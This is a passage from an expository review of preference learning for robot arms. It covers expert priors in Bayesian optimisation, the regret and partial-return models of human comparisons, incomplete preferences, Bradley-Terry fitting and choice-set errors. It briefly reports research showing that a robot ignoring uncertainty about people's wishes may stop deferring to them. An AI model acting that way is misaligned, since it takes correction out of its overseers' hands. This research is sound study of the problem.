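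A weakness of this calculation is that 80 owners in 100 would also pick the farther path if every owner gave the laptop the same weight of 1.4. Mikkola and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty. An expert's prediction combines uncertainty about what people want with randomness in how they answer, and the designer cannot separate the two from one number. To help separate them, the designer could also estimate how often the same owner would repeat her choice.

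Checking predictions also exposes priors that only look neutral. Suppose an engineer who does not want to favour any answer gives the laptop weight a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1,000. This puts more than 99% of the probability on weights above 5 or below -5. A person with such a weight would pick her preferred path more than 99% of the time, even when the paths differed by only one unit. The engineer has unintentionally assumed that nearly everybody has extreme views about laptops. Mikkola and colleagues advise against practically flat priors.

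They also concede that elicitation is still rare in practice. Good software is scarce, few studies have compared the methods, and there is no standard way to check that a prior matches what the expert believes. But a rough prior may be enough if it has the right order of magnitude and excludes absurd values. Elicitation is most worthwhile when the expert knows a lot and data are limited, which is often the case in robotics.

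### Finding good settings in few trials

Each time the arm tries a new height and speed, the trial takes time and may end in a spill. Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding good settings in as few trials as possible:

1. The robot tries a handful of settings and scores each one.
2. It fits a model, called a surrogate, that predicts the score of every untried setting and how uncertain that prediction is. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which typically assumes that similar settings have similar scores. Its uncertainty is small near settings the robot has tried and grows with distance from them.
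3. It uses the surrogate to calculate how worthwhile it would be to try each candidate, and tries the best one.
4. It adds the result to its data and returns to step 2.

The formula in step 3 is called an acquisition function. The most common one is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best score so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. Suppose the best score so far is 70. The surrogate predicts 72 for one candidate, with a standard deviation of 1, and 68 for another, with a standard deviation of 8. The expected improvement is 2.0 for the first and 2.3 for the second, so the robot tries the second. Its predicted score is below the current best, but it has a fair chance of being much better.

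Nothing in this procedure uses the operator's knowledge of where to look. Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*, add it with a single multiplication:

A′(x) = A(x) × π(x)^(c/n)

Here A(x) is the acquisition function's value for the setting x, π(x) is the prior probability density that x is the best setting, n is the number of the current step, and c is the operator's confidence. (The paper's symbol for c is β.) As n grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the multiplier approaches 1 everywhere, so the prior gradually stops affecting the search.

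Under the operator's bell curve, the density at 48 cm is 1% of its peak at 30 cm. With c = 10, the rule multiplies the value of trying 48 cm, relative to 30 cm, by the following factors:

| Step | Factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 10 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.63 |

At step 1 the robot has practically no chance of trying 48 cm. By step 20 it will try 48 cm if the expected improvement there is more than ten times that at 30 cm. Hvarfner and colleagues set c to a tenth of the planned number of trials, so c = 10 for a run of 100.

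They also prove that a wrong prior does no lasting harm. With expected improvement as the acquisition function, the worst-case error after n steps is at most (π_max / π_min)^(c/n) times the bound without a prior, where π_max and π_min are the prior's highest and lowest densities in the search space and c is a constant. If the highest density is 100 times the lowest and c = 10, this factor is 100 at step 10, about 1.6 at step 100, and about 1.05 at step 1,000. The proof requires the prior to be above zero everywhere, since otherwise the factor would be infinite. A bell curve is above zero everywhere but can fall so low that the bound is too loose to be useful within a realistic number of trials.

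Hvarfner and colleagues tested the rule on a standard mathematical function and on hyperparameter tuning, which means choosing settings such as the learning rate before training a machine-learning model. Some of the priors they tested were narrow and centred on the worst region of the search space. Over 100 steps, πBO recovered from these priors and reached about the same regret as a standard optimiser. Regret here is how far the best setting found falls short of the best available. With reasonable priors, πBO was much faster. In one image-recognition task, it did better after 4 trials than ordinary Bayesian optimisation did after 50. They caution that a high c in a short run can confine the search to the region the user already believed in.

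### Operators' priors on an industrial robot

The most direct evidence from robotics comes from Mayr, Hvarfner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Skill-based Industrial Robot Tasks with User Priors*, who used πBO to tune a robot arm's skills. The robot learned three tasks in simulation:

- **Inserting a peg.** The arm searched for the hole by moving the peg in a spiral while pressing down. It had to learn the spiral's speed, spacing and maximum radius, and the downward force.
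- **Pushing an object.** The arm pushed an unevenly weighted object into a corner. It had to learn where to begin and end the push, since pushing from the wrong place would turn the object.
- **Avoiding an obstacle.** The arm moved over an engine block to the other side. It had to learn the points to aim for and when to switch from one to the next.

Each task had two goals that could conflict. The robot had to do the job well while using little force or, in the obstacle task, keeping a safe distance. Mayr and colleagues looked for settings that no other setting beat on both goals, rather than combining the goals into a single score. An operator could then choose from this set, known as the Pareto front. They measured the quality of a front by its hypervolume, which for two goals is the area it covers on a graph of the two scores.

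An expert operator stated a bell-curve prior for each setting before the experiments and did not change it afterwards. The researchers also wrote deliberately misleading priors, which put very high density at an outer edge of the search space. They compared the results with those from Bayesian optimisation without a prior, random search, and settings drawn at random from the operator's prior. They ran every combination 20 times.

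On the pushing and obstacle tasks, the operator's priors raised the final hypervolume by about 40% over Bayesian optimisation without a prior. With them, the robot needed less than 40% of the trials to match the final results of the methods without priors. Settings drawn from the operator's prior without learning did significantly worse on both tasks, so her guesses alone do not explain the gain. The misleading priors generally hampered learning. On the peg task, the operator's prior made no difference and the robot recovered quickly from the misleading one. Mayr and colleagues take this as a sign that the simulated task was easy to learn.

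They then repeated the peg and obstacle tasks on a real arm, with four runs for each method. Besides the operator's priors, they tested priors built from a simulation. For these they took the Pareto front from one simulated run that had used no prior and placed a small bell curve on each of its points, so no operator had to state anything. With either kind of prior, the robot needed less than 30% of the trials to match Bayesian optimisation without a prior. This time the peg task benefited too, perhaps because it was harder in reality than in simulation. The priors also made the learning itself gentler:

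| Prior | Average force while learning the peg task | Times an operator had to step in during the obstacle task |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 24.25 |
| From simulation | 32% lower | 4.5 |
| From the operator | 47% lower | 10.75 |

The operator's priors eventually gave better settings than the simulation priors did, but the simulation priors caused fewer forceful collisions. An engineer who has a reasonable simulation could therefore start with its results, particularly if no experienced operator is available.

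These results are better evidence of the benefits of good priors than of the danger of bad ones. The researchers tested the misleading priors only in simulation, where a collision does no damage, and described these priors as a choice that a reasonable operator would probably not make. On a real arm, a misleading prior would do most of its harm in the first trials, when πBO gives it the most influence, and that influence would fade too late to prevent a collision on the second trial.

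### Rejecting a misleading prior

πBO reduces a prior's influence at the same rate whether the prior is right or wrong. Several newer methods try to detect a bad prior or to limit its effect from the beginning.

Fehring, Wever and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization*, present DynaBO, which lets a user add priors at any time during the search. Each one then fades according to its own age. Before accepting a prior, DynaBO draws some settings from it and some from the area around the best setting so far. It uses the surrogate to estimate how promising each setting is, with an allowance for uncertainty so that unexplored areas get the benefit of the doubt. It accepts the prior if

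average promise under the prior − average promise near the best setting ≥ τ

The researchers set the threshold τ to −0.15, so a prior can pass even if its area looks slightly worse than the current best one. For example, DynaBO would accept a prior whose area averaged 0.60 when the current best area averaged 0.70 on the same scale, but it would reject one whose area averaged 0.50. Fehring and colleagues suggest showing the user a rejection as a warning that she can overrule.

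The tests of DynaBO used artificial priors, some of which deliberately pointed to poor regions. DynaBO's check for deceptive priors improved results markedly on every set of problems except language model training, where it often failed to recognise them. On two other problems the check was too cautious and rejected helpful priors, so DynaBO performed worse than πBO until it received a second prior. With a Gaussian process as the surrogate, both πBO and DynaBO recovered from deceptive priors without the check, but with a random forest, another common surrogate, recovery depended on the check.

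DisCoMBO, from Seng, Wittelsbach and Kersting (2026), in *DisCoMBO*, checks individual suggestions instead of a whole prior. It learns a joint distribution of settings and scores, and calculates how typical a suggested setting would be of those that achieve the best score so far. For a single setting, this conformance score is twice the probability of the smaller tail:

ρ = 2 × min(F(x), 1 − F(x))

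where F(x) is the probability of a value below x. Suppose that, given the best score so far, the model expects a height of about 30 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A suggestion of 34 cm then scores 0.42, while 42 cm scores only 0.016. With a threshold of 0.05, say, DisCoMBO would use the first and discard the second. It also consults the prior less and less often as the search continues. One drawback follows from the definition. A correct suggestion that lies far from everything the optimiser has tried can score as badly as a foolish one.

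Both checks compare the prior with what the optimiser has learned, so they have little to work with in the first few trials. Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato (2026), in *HAPBO*, avoid this problem by never deciding whether the prior is wrong. They scale the prior so that π(x) lies between 0 and 1, and multiply the acquisition function by

M(x) = (1 − a) + a π(x)

where a is the level of trust in the prior, with a maximum of 0.9. Even a setting with π(x) = 0 keeps a tenth of its value, so the prior can never rule it out. In the earlier example, HAPBO at full trust would multiply the value of trying 48 cm by about 0.11 at every step. That is far milder than πBO's 10⁻²⁰ at step 1, but HAPBO's multiplier never fades, and from step 21 onwards πBO gives 48 cm the better chance. For expected improvement without measurement noise, Giroux and colleagues prove that a wrong prior worsens the standard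 bound on regret, which again scores the optimiser, by a factor of at most 10.

For a robot that can run only a dozen trials, a limit that applies from the first trial seems more useful than a guarantee about the thousandth. But nobody has tested this on a robot. Fehring and colleagues tested DynaBO only on hyperparameter tuning, and Seng and colleagues tested DisCoMBO only on automated machine learning, materials design and wind farm layout. Giroux and colleagues tested HAPBO on hyperparameter tuning, artificial functions, solar plant design, and electrically stimulating rats' brains to produce muscle responses. The stimulation task is the closest to robotics because every trial physically acts on a body. HAPBO improved results on that task and on the solar plant with only 12 to 20 trials.

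All of these safeguards also depend on the optimiser measuring the right score. They can help a robot recover from a bad guess about how high to carry the cup, but the robot cannot use them to discover that its owner cares about the laptop.

### Priors written by language models

An operator may know a great deal but be unable to state quartiles. HAPBO lets her describe what she knows in ordinary words, such as "keep well above the laptop, but not so high that the cup swings". A language model reads her description and a description of the task, then translates them into beliefs of a few fixed kinds, for example that good values lie in a certain range or that two settings interact. A program then turns these beliefs into π(x) without the language model, so the same beliefs always produce the same prior, and an engineer can read them before they are converted. The language model can also add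 beliefs that the operator didn't state, or supply all of them.

HAPBO calculates how much to trust each belief from the language model's stated confidence and the belief's source, giving more trust to beliefs from a human expert. But stated confidence may not be reliable. In *CALIPER*, Chen, Ban and Fu (2026) argue that a language model's prior should have influence only to the extent that observed results support it, and they treat the model's confidence as another claim to check.

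In CALIPER, a language model plays several expert roles and, in each one, predicts a score for every candidate. The system weights the roles separately for each goal, favouring those whose predictions have been accurate, because a role may be reliable about one goal and misleading about another. It subtracts the combined prediction from the observed scores and fits the surrogate to the difference, much as Cao and colleagues' residual reward adds a learned correction to a reward written in advance. It also calculates how well each of three options would have explained the results so far: using the prior with its stated confidence, using the prior but ignoring that confidence, and dropping the prior. It then relies more on the options that explain the results best. If dropping the prior does best, the system moves back towards ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

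Chen and colleagues tested CALIPER on artificial problems and on three collections of molecules. Adding it to a strong standard optimiser improved or matched the results on all three collections, while language-model priors without these checks helped on some and hurt on others. On the collection about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the language model's predictions were systematically biased, and combining several experts brought only a small gain. A prior that the researchers built to be accurate helped more, so the quality of the prior was limiting the gain. This work did not involve robots either.

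### Prior knowledge when people change

A robot that keeps working for the same person acquires its own prior, because it starts each day with what it has already learned. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2020) studied the consequences in *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning*. Participants made hand gestures, and a robot arm had to learn which action each gesture called for. Feedback came from electrodes on the participant's head, which recorded a brain signal that appears when a person sees something go wrong. The robot received a reward of −0.25 if the system detected this signal and 1 otherwise.

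The camera misread some gestures, and the system sometimes missed the brain signal or detected it by mistake. Some participants changed a gesture partway through without noticing, for instance by closing a hand they had held open. Two errors could cancel out. If the camera recorded a "left" gesture as "right" and the arm moved left, the participant saw nothing wrong. A false detection of the brain signal then correctly taught the robot not to move left when it recorded "right".

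The robot learned successfully with every participant when it had prior knowledge, and with all but one when it had none. It settled on the correct actions faster with prior knowledge, but changes during the session disturbed its learning more.

The laptop example shows why a prior can have both effects. Suppose a robot arm starts with a prior of 0.2 that its owner cares about laptops. Its owner does care, and her 20 agreeing answers raise the odds to about 20,000 to 1. She then sells the arm to somebody who doesn't care about laptops and picks each trajectory half the time. The new owner must answer about two dozen questions, on average, before the probability falls below one half, whereas a new robot with a prior of 0.2 starts below one half. Anyone who inherits a prior that the robot built from careless demonstrations has the same problem. If an engineer lowers the robot's certainty to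 0.99 before handing it over, about a dozen answers are enough.

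## Modelling how people compare two behaviours

A robot with a complete feature list and a sensible prior can still learn the wrong weights if it misinterprets people's answers. The Bradley-Terry formula converts a difference in reward into the probability of each answer, but someone must first choose which reward to put into it. In much recent research, people watch short clips instead of whole trajectories, and they may judge a clip by what happens in it or by what it is likely to lead to.

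### Reward collected and reward lost

Suppose the arm has to put a cup down on a marked spot and loses one point for every second it takes. One clip shows it moving towards the spot for two seconds, and another shows it moving away for two seconds. Both clips score −2, but almost anyone would pick the first.

The usual human model cannot explain that choice. It assumes that people compare clips by partial return, R, the total reward collected within each clip, so it puts the difference R(A) − R(B) into the Bradley-Terry formula.

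Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret instead. Regret here explains a human preference. It measures how far a clip falls short of the best behaviour available from its starting point:

regret(A) = V(start of A) − [R(A) + V(end of A)]

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [regret(B) − regret(A)]))

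V is the most reward the robot could still collect between a given position and the end of the task. If both clips start five seconds away from the spot, V is −5 at the start, and the calculation is:

| Clip | Partial return | V at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves away from the spot | −2 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |
| Moves towards the spot | −2 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |

With β = 1, the partial return model predicts an even split. The regret model predicts that people will choose the better clip with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−4)), or about 98%. (A grid-world example in Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, has the same totals and regrets.)

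If people do answer this way, a robot that assumes partial return will attribute lopsided answers about two equally long clips to some other difference between the clips, such as the height of the cup. A robot with a missing feature does much the same.

The two models agree when both behaviours start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no randomness. Two complete trajectories of the coffee-carrying arm usually meet these conditions, so the choice of model matters mainly for partial clips.

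Partial return and regret also differ when outcomes depend on chance. The general version of regret compares the expected result of each action with that of the best action, so luck doesn't affect it. Knox and colleagues give the example of a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing, where a loss subtracts 10 points and declining leaves the score unchanged. The gamble is worth taking if a win adds 11 points and a mistake if it adds 9. Someone who always prefers the higher partial return ranks winning above declining and declining above losing in both cases, so the robot can't learn from her answers whether to gamble. Someone who judges by regret prefers gambling in the first case and declining in the second, whatever the outcome in the clip.

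### Which model fits people's answers

To compare the models, Knox and colleagues needed to know what people were trying to achieve, so they assigned the goal. Participants recruited online learned to steer a delivery van around a grid of streets. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After some practice, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips and could answer "same" or "can't tell" instead of choosing. The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers and removed people who did poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep. This left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

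The regret model fitted these answers better, with an average prediction error (measured as cross-entropy) of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These errors correspond to probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50% for a typical answer. The advantage is small, and neither model predicts individual answers well. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more (a correlation of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001), so they were evidently considering more than the points collected.

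The researchers then used each model to learn a reward from the answers and let a simulated van maximise it. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model's average score was nearly always slightly higher. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the partial return model's results. Without this batch, the van using that model's reward did worse than one moving at random.

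The second batch was necessary because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the partial return model's predictions for clips of equal length. If every second of the arm's task earned +1 point instead of −1, the difference in partial return between two such clips would stay the same, but the arm would earn the most by never putting the cup down. Comparing a clip in which the task ends early with one in which it continues can help distinguish the two rewards. The regret model avoids the problem because a constant that changes the best behaviour also changes the regrets. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret always identify a reward that makes the right behaviour best, while unlimited answers based on partial return sometimes don't.

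Using regret takes extra computation, because the robot must calculate V for every reward it considers. This means repeatedly working out the best possible behaviour while it is still learning what people want. Knox and colleagues approximated V from a collection of behaviours they had computed in advance, which is feasible on a small grid but much harder for a real arm. Using regret also means assuming that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it. An owner who doesn't realise that the arm can reach around the laptop may see nothing wrong with a clip in which it reaches over the top.

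### Mistaking advantage for reward

The 2023 follow-up explains why robots trained on the partial return model often work well even if people judge by regret. Both models compare a quantity summed over one clip with the same quantity summed over the other, and training finds the quantity that best fits people's answers. If people answer by regret, that quantity is the optimal advantage, which is the expected total reward after an action minus the expected total reward after the best action. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action in any situation and negative for every worse action.

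In the cup example, a second of movement towards the spot has an advantage of 0 and a second of movement away from it has an advantage of −2. A robot that mistakes these numbers for rewards will still move towards the spot, because the best actions score 0 and all others score less, so no behaviour can total more than 0. The mistake also speeds up learning here, because the robot receives the full penalty for a bad move immediately. In simulations on 100 grid worlds, a standard learning algorithm learned faster from the advantage than from the true reward.

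This argument depends on the best action scoring exactly 0 in every situation, which is rarely true of learned estimates. Suppose the estimates are all 1.5 too high. A second of movement towards the spot then scores 1.5 and a second of movement away from it scores −0.5. The arm could go back and forth for ever and gain half a point per second on average, which is more than it would gain by finishing. If the estimates are too low, the robot loses points every extra second, and one that is supposed to keep working may try to end the task. Knox and colleagues compared the mistaken use with the correct one, in which the robot takes the action with the highest estimated advantage. The results differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers had correctly predicted which method would do better, based on whether the robot could gain points by going round in a loop.

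The researchers recommend including clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each further step. This moves the best scores closer to 0 but not all the way, and the researchers warn against trusting the partial return model based on these results. Another drawback is that an advantage describes the best action in only one setting. If somebody moves the marked spot, a penalty of one point per second still makes sense, but the old advantages send the cup to the old place.

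### Training people to fit the model

Instead of looking for a better model of people, researchers can try to make people answer as the model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this with the same delivery game:

- **Showing the numbers.** The screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret. This requires knowing the reward already, so it only tests whether people can be influenced at all.
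- **Training.** People learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised using it to compare clips, and received feedback. In a further test, they trained on the delivery game and then compared clips from a space game with different rewards.
- **Changing the question.** The screen asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage regret. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?"

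The table gives the share of answers that matched the intended model, assuming it always favours the clip with the better number.

| Intervention | Intended model | People (intervention / control) | Control | With intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
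| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In all four control groups, regret matched more answers than partial return did, which supports the 2022 finding. It also left less room for improvement. People trained to use regret did not carry the training over to the new game, and they reported more difficulty concentrating than those who had learned partial return. The question about decision-making had no detectable effect (p = 0.71). In another version of the game, where tunnels moved the van to a random place, neither reworded question shifted answers significantly towards its intended model, and one shifted them significantly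 towards the other model.

The rewards learned from the influenced answers usually led to near-optimal driving more often than the rewards learned from the control group's answers. Training in partial return was the exception. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attributed this at least partly to the constant described above, because adding 50 artificial comparisons in which one clip ended early improved the results. The groups were small and carefully selected, with comprehension and attention checks removing 19 of 49 participants from the first training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment.

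Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that teaching people how to answer doesn't defeat the purpose of asking them, because it changes how people express their goals and not the goals themselves. No wording is neutral anyway, and they cite evidence that people often adjust their answers when they know they are training a machine. When asked "Which path do you prefer?", each person has to decide whether to consider where a clip is leading, and the robot can't tell what they decided. A more precise question removes some of that ambiguity, and the improvement in driving suggests that the answers conveyed the assigned goal better.

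But the goal was assigned, so the experiments cannot show whether training would distort what owners want for themselves. Two results suggest that it might. People trained in partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 6.3 for regret. They also answered "can't tell" only 3 times in 500, compared with 27 times in the control group and 9 times after training in regret. Adding up points produces an answer even when a person has no preference. For people's own goals, it seems safer to start from a model close to how they already answer and to limit training to rules they agree with.

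### When people have no settled preference

Most human models assume that the person knows what she wants and only makes mistakes in expressing it. *Learning "known" information when the information is not actually known*, a forum post, shows how this can go wrong with an example in which an AI asks someone what she really wants. She says money and, when asked again, says she is sure. If the AI assumes that she knows her full goal, it will pursue only money. If it assumes that her views are partial and suited to ordinary situations, it will ask about unusual ones, such as having plenty of money but nothing to buy and no friends. An owner who has only seen the robot arm work at an empty table may also be sure she knows what matters to her, even though her view is incomplete.

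Even someone who thinks hard may be unable to choose. Suppose a person is comparing path A, which keeps the coffee one unit farther from the laptop, with path B, which keeps it one unit farther from her. If she considers them equally good, a slight improvement to either should make her prefer that one. If she can't weigh the laptop against her own safety, a slight improvement won't help, and her honest answer is "cannot say". *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) makes the related point that whether two options are equally good or can't be compared depends on the person's preferences, not on the options. One shopper may find three apples and four oranges exactly as good as one apple and seven oranges, while another neither prefers one bundle nor considers them equally good.

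Forcing a person to choose between two options hides whether she can compare them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person who must choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to the robot, because she may pick at random and choose differently when asked again. They also show that when people seem less than fully rational, a robot that ignores its uncertainty about their wishes may stop deferring to them.

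This can severely distort the estimated weights. If she picks A and B equally often, fitting the Bradley-Terry model gives the two distances equal weights. Suppose the robot then improves A so that it stays 1.5 units farther from the laptop, and she still can't choose. Only zero weights on both distances predict an even split on both questions. The robot therefore infers that she cares about neither the laptop nor the person, when in fact she couldn't choose because she cares about both. If it also estimates β, it may instead infer that she answers at random.

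#### Allowing other answers

The simplest improvement is to add an "about equal" button. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) notes that people may answer more erratically when they are indifferent, which is one reason to let them say so. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) models this answer with a minimum perceivable difference, δ, for robots that ask preference queries. With β = 1, the probability of choosing A is

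P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − [R(A) − R(B)]))

The formula for B is the same with the rewards swapped, and the remaining probability goes to "about equal". In the earlier laptop query, with δ = 1, a person who cares about the laptop says "about equal" 22% of the time, and a person who doesn't care says it 46% of the time. The answer therefore lowers the probability that she cares from 0.2 to about 0.11. This inference is sensible if she means that the trajectories are equally good, but the robot has again learned the wrong thing if she pressed the button because she could not decide.

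A robot that offers "cannot say" as a separate answer needs a model of when people give it. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, give the person several rewards, one for each goal, instead of a single total. For two goals, let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which A beats B on each. Each possible answer then has a score:

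- A is better: (d₁ + d₂) / 2
- B is better: −(d₁ + d₂) / 2
- Equal: a
- Cannot say: c |d₁ − d₂| / √2 + b

The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. The constants a and b set how readily the person gives the last two answers, and c sets how sensitive she is to conflict between the goals. With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the model predicts:

| Comparison | A is better | B is better | Equal | Cannot say |
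|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is 4 better on both goals | 93.6% | 0.03% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| No difference on either goal | 17.5% | 17.5% | 47.5% | 17.5% |
| A is 4 better on one goal and 4 worse on the other | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 98.4% |

The robot can now infer from "cannot say" that the paths differ a lot, in opposite directions on different goals, which is close to the opposite of "equal". Researchers commonly discard such answers and so lose the evidence about which goals conflict.

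The designer has to specify how many goals the model includes. Drago and colleagues also prove that, with two or more goals, no model meeting their basic requirements has the bowl-shaped training error that leads reliably to the best fit. They consider only people who can't choose because their goals conflict, but people can also give that answer because a video is unclear or a question is badly worded. A robot that learns two rewards generally ends up with a Pareto front of behaviours instead of a single best one, so somebody still has to decide, for example, how close the coffee may come to a person to protect a laptop.

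### What a Bradley-Terry fit recovers when its assumptions fail

The Bradley-Terry model can also fail when people's answers are clear. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes people who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because a different aspect of the behaviour matters most in each comparison. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle, but training will still output a set of scores.

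Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, with enough data, training finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest to people's actual ones, weighting each pair by how often people compared it. Closeness here means low Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. The result therefore depends on which questions the robot asked as well as on what people want.

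Suppose people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. If the robot asks about all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives them equal scores. If it asks about A and B ten times as often as about each of the other pairs, the best fit ranks A first, C second and B last:

| Comparison | People's answers | Prediction, pairs asked equally | Prediction, A and B asked ten times as often |
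|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 50% | 67% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% | 41% |
| C over A | 70% | 50% | 41% |

Asking mostly about B and C would have put B first, even though nobody's preferences had changed. Each ranking would look like a finding about what people want.

Disagreement between people has a similar effect. In a shared office, 60% of the staff might rank a robot arm's three possible paths A, B, C, while the other 40% rank them B, C, A. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward, Bradley-Terry learning ranks options by their Borda score, the average share of people who prefer an option to each alternative. If the robot asks about all pairs equally often, A scores 0.6, B scores (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7, and C scores 0.2, so the arm takes path B even though most of the staff prefer A. That may be a reasonable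 compromise, since nobody ranks B last, but nobody in the office chose this voting rule. Comparisons of two options can also hide disagreement. An even split on every pair could come from two groups with opposite rankings or from people who don't care. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that identifying such groups requires rankings of three or more options.

More data of the same kind doesn't remove these errors. Pukdee and colleagues trained models on simulated answers that did or did not follow the Bradley-Terry formula. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the answers followed the formula, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when they did not. In both cases the learned scores got steadily closer to those of the best Bradley-Terry fit, so a designer who checked only whether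 the scores had settled would have missed the remaining error.

The choice of comparisons affects the accuracy of the learned reward even without a cycle. Working with language models, Pukdee and colleagues trained rewards on 10,000 comparisons from each of several collections and tested each on the same general-purpose questions. Two collections focused on safety gave accuracies of 74.0% and 74.8%. A third, whose comparisons covered the differences in the test much better, reached 78.4%, even though its rewards for good and bad answers were closer together. A robot taught only with comparisons about spilling could similarly do poorly on questions about speed.

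Pukdee and colleagues also say that the formula is appropriate if the data look as though the preferred options were drawn from one pool and the rejected options, independently, from another. An option's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between its frequency among the preferred options and its frequency among the rejected ones. A path that makes up 6% of the preferred options and 2% of the rejected ones scores log 3, or about 1.1. Strong dependence between preferred and rejected options is a warning sign, for instance when somebody creates the preferred option by editing the rejected one. Mehta and Losey's automatic comparisons would merit a check because each rejected path is a distorted version of a preferred one. Dependent data can still happen to fit the formula, though. Standard statistical tests can detect dependence in simple cases, but Pukdee and colleagues expect them to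 be difficult to apply to data with many dimensions, which would include most robot trajectories.

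## Modelling how people demonstrate and correct

When a robot asks someone to compare two behaviours, it knows both options because it chose them. A demonstration or correction shows only what the person did. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes the Boltzmann-rational formula as still the most common model of human feedback. To apply it to a demonstration or correction, the robot must assume what else the person could have done. It must also make assumptions about whether they were trying to teach, what mistakes they tend to make, and how skilled they are.

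### What the person could have done

When a person gives a demonstration, the robot has to guess her choice set, meaning the options she was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all she notices, although a cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she considered both will wrongly conclude that she prefers to pay more for flashy packaging and fewer peanuts.

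A novice guiding the coffee-carrying arm can mislead a robot in the same way. Suppose she can't hold the cup any straighter than 20° from upright, so her real options are 20° and 30°, and she picks 20°. The robot starts with even odds on two hypotheses. Either she wants the cup level, and each 10° of tilt costs one point, or she wants it tipped, and each 10° earns one. With β = 1, its conclusion depends heavily on the options it assumes:

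| Options the robot assumes | Probability that she wants the cup level |
|---|---|
| 20° and 30° (correct) | 73% |
| 0°, 10°, 20° and 30° | 27% |
| 0°, 10° and 20° | 12% |
| 20° only | 50% |

Freedman and colleagues sort such mismatches into classes by whether the best behaviour was available to the person and by how the robot's assumed options overlap with the person's actual options. They leave out cases where the person does something the robot assumed was impossible, because the robot can detect those and switch to a safe fallback. They simulated people demonstrating routes across four grids with patches of lava, 24 times for each class. They measured regret against a robot that knows the correct choice set, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

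| Class | Was the best behaviour open to the person? | Options the robot assumes | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Only some of hers | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | All of hers and some extra | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Some of hers and some extra | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | All of hers and some extra | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Some of hers and some extra | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most mismatches did not affect the robot's performance. In a few B3 cases, however, the robot performed very badly, with regret as high as 24.7.

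The researchers prove that A1 and A2 mirror each other exactly. Suppose the person has one set of options, the robot assumes another, and the robot loses 3 points as a result. If the two sets are swapped, and the person would choose the same behaviour from either, the robot makes the same two calculations with their roles reversed and gains 3 points. When both arrangements are equally likely, the average regret is zero, although an individual robot can still lose points.

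B3 is worse because the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list. In the third row of the cup example, which is a B3 case, the list includes the straighter positions that the novice couldn't reach but not the 30° tilt that she avoided, so the robot concludes almost the opposite of the truth.

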